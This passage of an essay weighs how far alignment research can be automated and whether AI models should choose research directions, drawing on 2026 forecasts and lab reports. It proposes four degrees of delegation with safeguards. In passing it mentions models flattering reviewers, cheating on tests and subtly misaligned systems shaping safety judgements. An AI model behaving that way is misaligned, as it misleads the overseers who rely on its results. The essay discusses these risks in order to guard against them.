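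Human practices can lapse quickly, too. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. That probably saved everyone time, but if researchers also stopped arguing about research directions, they would lose the practice they need to notice a bad recommendation.

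### Will human judgement remain the bottleneck?

The most detailed forecast that people will keep choosing research directions is David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, written in March 2026 for a team that sets research agendas. It divides alignment research into four kinds of work. Execution means carrying out a specified experiment. Open-ended technical work includes designing a new test or extending a known method. Formalisation turns a vague worry into a precise question, for instance by defining deceptive alignment well enough that someone could write a test for it and trust the result. Strategic judgement decides which directions are worth pursuing.

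Africa expects automation to come fastest where people can check results easily, specify the task well, get quick feedback, find plenty of training data and stay within one field. Execution has most of these properties. Strategic judgement has almost none, so he expects it to be automated last. AI might roughly double the speed of formalisation by suggesting possibilities, but he expects no larger change in the 18 months to September 2027. On this view, funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement, and pay instead for researchers with good taste and for the tools to make use of that taste.

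Africa admits that he has little evidence on the last two kinds. In three of its five research agendas, his team says it hasn't found the right precise questions, and nobody had claimed to automate strategic judgement. He also says he could be wrong if new tools can check claims about alignment quickly, if training on other reasoning carries over, or if taste is mostly search, with human intuition jumping to answers that a machine could find by trying many possibilities.

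About half of the 18 months has passed. Baig et al. found that models still agree with experienced safety researchers less often than those researchers' colleagues do, and Hall and Myers found that the newest models mostly fail to pick better questions. Both results support Africa's view. But the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested already beats experts at designing experiments on a fixed problem, which is part of his second kind of work. He also expected well-specified mathematical work to lag behind experimental machine learning by six to twelve months, but by November Hall and Myers could describe AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics remarkably quickly. Because answers in mathematics can be checked, this progress fits his reasons better than his timing.

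METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) poses a further challenge. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also concerns capabilities, where benchmarks can guide the work. A laboratory could move twice as fast with people choosing every direction, which is why Africa expects good direction-setting to become more valuable as execution gets easier.

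### Measuring more, or automating despite the risk

Some researchers would reduce the need for taste by turning alignment problems into scored tasks. In its August study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic replied to Bowkis and colleagues that it tests fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. This is a good answer for failures that benchmarks measure well. Agents can also work on useful tasks that aren't alignment problems, such as finding the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes a model safer.

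The reply leaves open who decides whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments that serve a given aim, conceptual research on what the aim should be and how to measure it, and work that makes particular systems more aligned. He argues that they differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned system could do. Turning a problem into a measurable task moves the difficult judgement into the conceptual research, which people may do once and then neglect.

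Companies may also be drawn towards what they can measure. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. If so, agents will get better at raising alignment scores before they get better at judging whether those scores matter.

Carlsmith accepts most of the risks but still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, mainly because he thinks time is short. He considers it unwise to count on the problem being easy, on having a long time to solve it, or on a sustained global pause. He also takes some comfort from the fact that evaluation is difficult in other fields. Companies want AI to do biology and capabilities research, where models that flatter reviewers or cheat on tests are also a problem, so they have a financial incentive to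 solve it. He concedes that the solutions might arrive too late, and that a failed training run does much less harm than a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

Under his plan, the research could run by itself while people stay to evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. That would save a lot of time, but people tend to become less vigilant in that role, and the plan relies on them to notice the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect them to miss.

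The main disagreement is about what a large amount of automated experimental work would achieve. Carlsmith expects it to improve the methods for evaluating research, which would help people judge the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that somebody must still combine the experiments into an overall judgement, and that a thousand experiments with a shared mistake may support that judgement no better than ten. They want reliable ways to train agents for such judgements before developers depend on them, but they don't oppose automation itself. Carlsmith adds that even unsuccessful automation could produce evidence of danger, which might persuade developers to slow down.

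### What the laboratories said in autumn 2026

In September people still set OpenAI's research priorities, but the company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Pachocki writes that the core challenge is to build such a system "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", but he doesn't say which decisions people would keep.

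Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. 杨 explains that "leads" means people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. The share had been below 1% in February, and in August Claude did none of the measured tasks with full autonomy.

This division of labour also appears outside research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. None of these statements describes a laboratory that lets AI choose its research directions.

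### Four degrees of delegation

A laboratory can hand over the choice of directions to a model in stages. The model could criticise human proposals, draw up shortlists, control a fixed part of the budget, or direct the whole programme.

| Role | What the model decides | Likely cost of a hidden error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Which objections to raise | People keep a bad project or drop a good one | Objections that often prove right |
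| Shortlister | Which proposals people read | A whole type of idea disappears | Few good proposals among its rejects |
| Allocator | How to spend a fixed share | That share, plus any misleading results | Good outcomes, and errors unlike people's |
| Director | The whole portfolio | Every project fails together | Reliable judgement where human approval is no guide |

**Critic.** People can check a model's objection, but when the model raises none, they have nothing specific to check. A team that treats "no serious problems" as approval gives the model more power than the team intended. To limit this, team members could write down their own views before reading the model's. The team can easily collect evidence on how reliable the objections are by recording them at the start of a project and seeing later which ones were right.

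A model that shortlists proposals is riskier than it looks, because people never see what it rejects. Suppose it cuts 100 proposals to ten and is biased against theoretical work. The people choosing from the list would be like Hogarth's manager, who never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. One remedy is to fill two of the ten places with randomly chosen rejects, without telling reviewers which they are. Over 40 rounds, reviewers would read 80 rejects. If one reject in twenty deserved a place, they would have a 98% chance of reading at least one that did. They would still have to recognise its merit, which they may not do if they share the model's bias.

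An allocator with a tenth of the budget can waste no more than a tenth. 杨 reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in one week of July, so a tenth of that would be 0.6% of the total. Giving a model this share could also make the portfolio more diverse. Suppose the directions people choose have a 0.2 chance of resting on a fatal mistake, and the model's have a 0.3 chance. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that both sets fail is 0.06. If the model has learned to imitate the same people and repeats all their mistakes, the probability is 0.2, and its share of the budget gives no protection. An allocator, unlike a critic, therefore needs evidence that its errors differ from those of the people around it.

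Even under the budget limit, one small project that wrongly concludes that a model is honest could affect a decision to deploy it. People would need to check the allocator's findings as carefully as anyone else's before using them in a safety assessment. They would also need to decide in advance what results would justify giving the allocator a larger share of the budget.

A director's portfolio can't be compared with one chosen by humans, because there isn't one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which agents propose new research programmes and measures, and people judge the output much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. People would still control the money, but they would rely on concepts and tests the agents had supplied. A record of good results on those tests would be weak evidence for keeping the director. Stronger evidence would have to come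 from questions it had not chosen, tests it had not designed, and judges who had not learned the field from its work.
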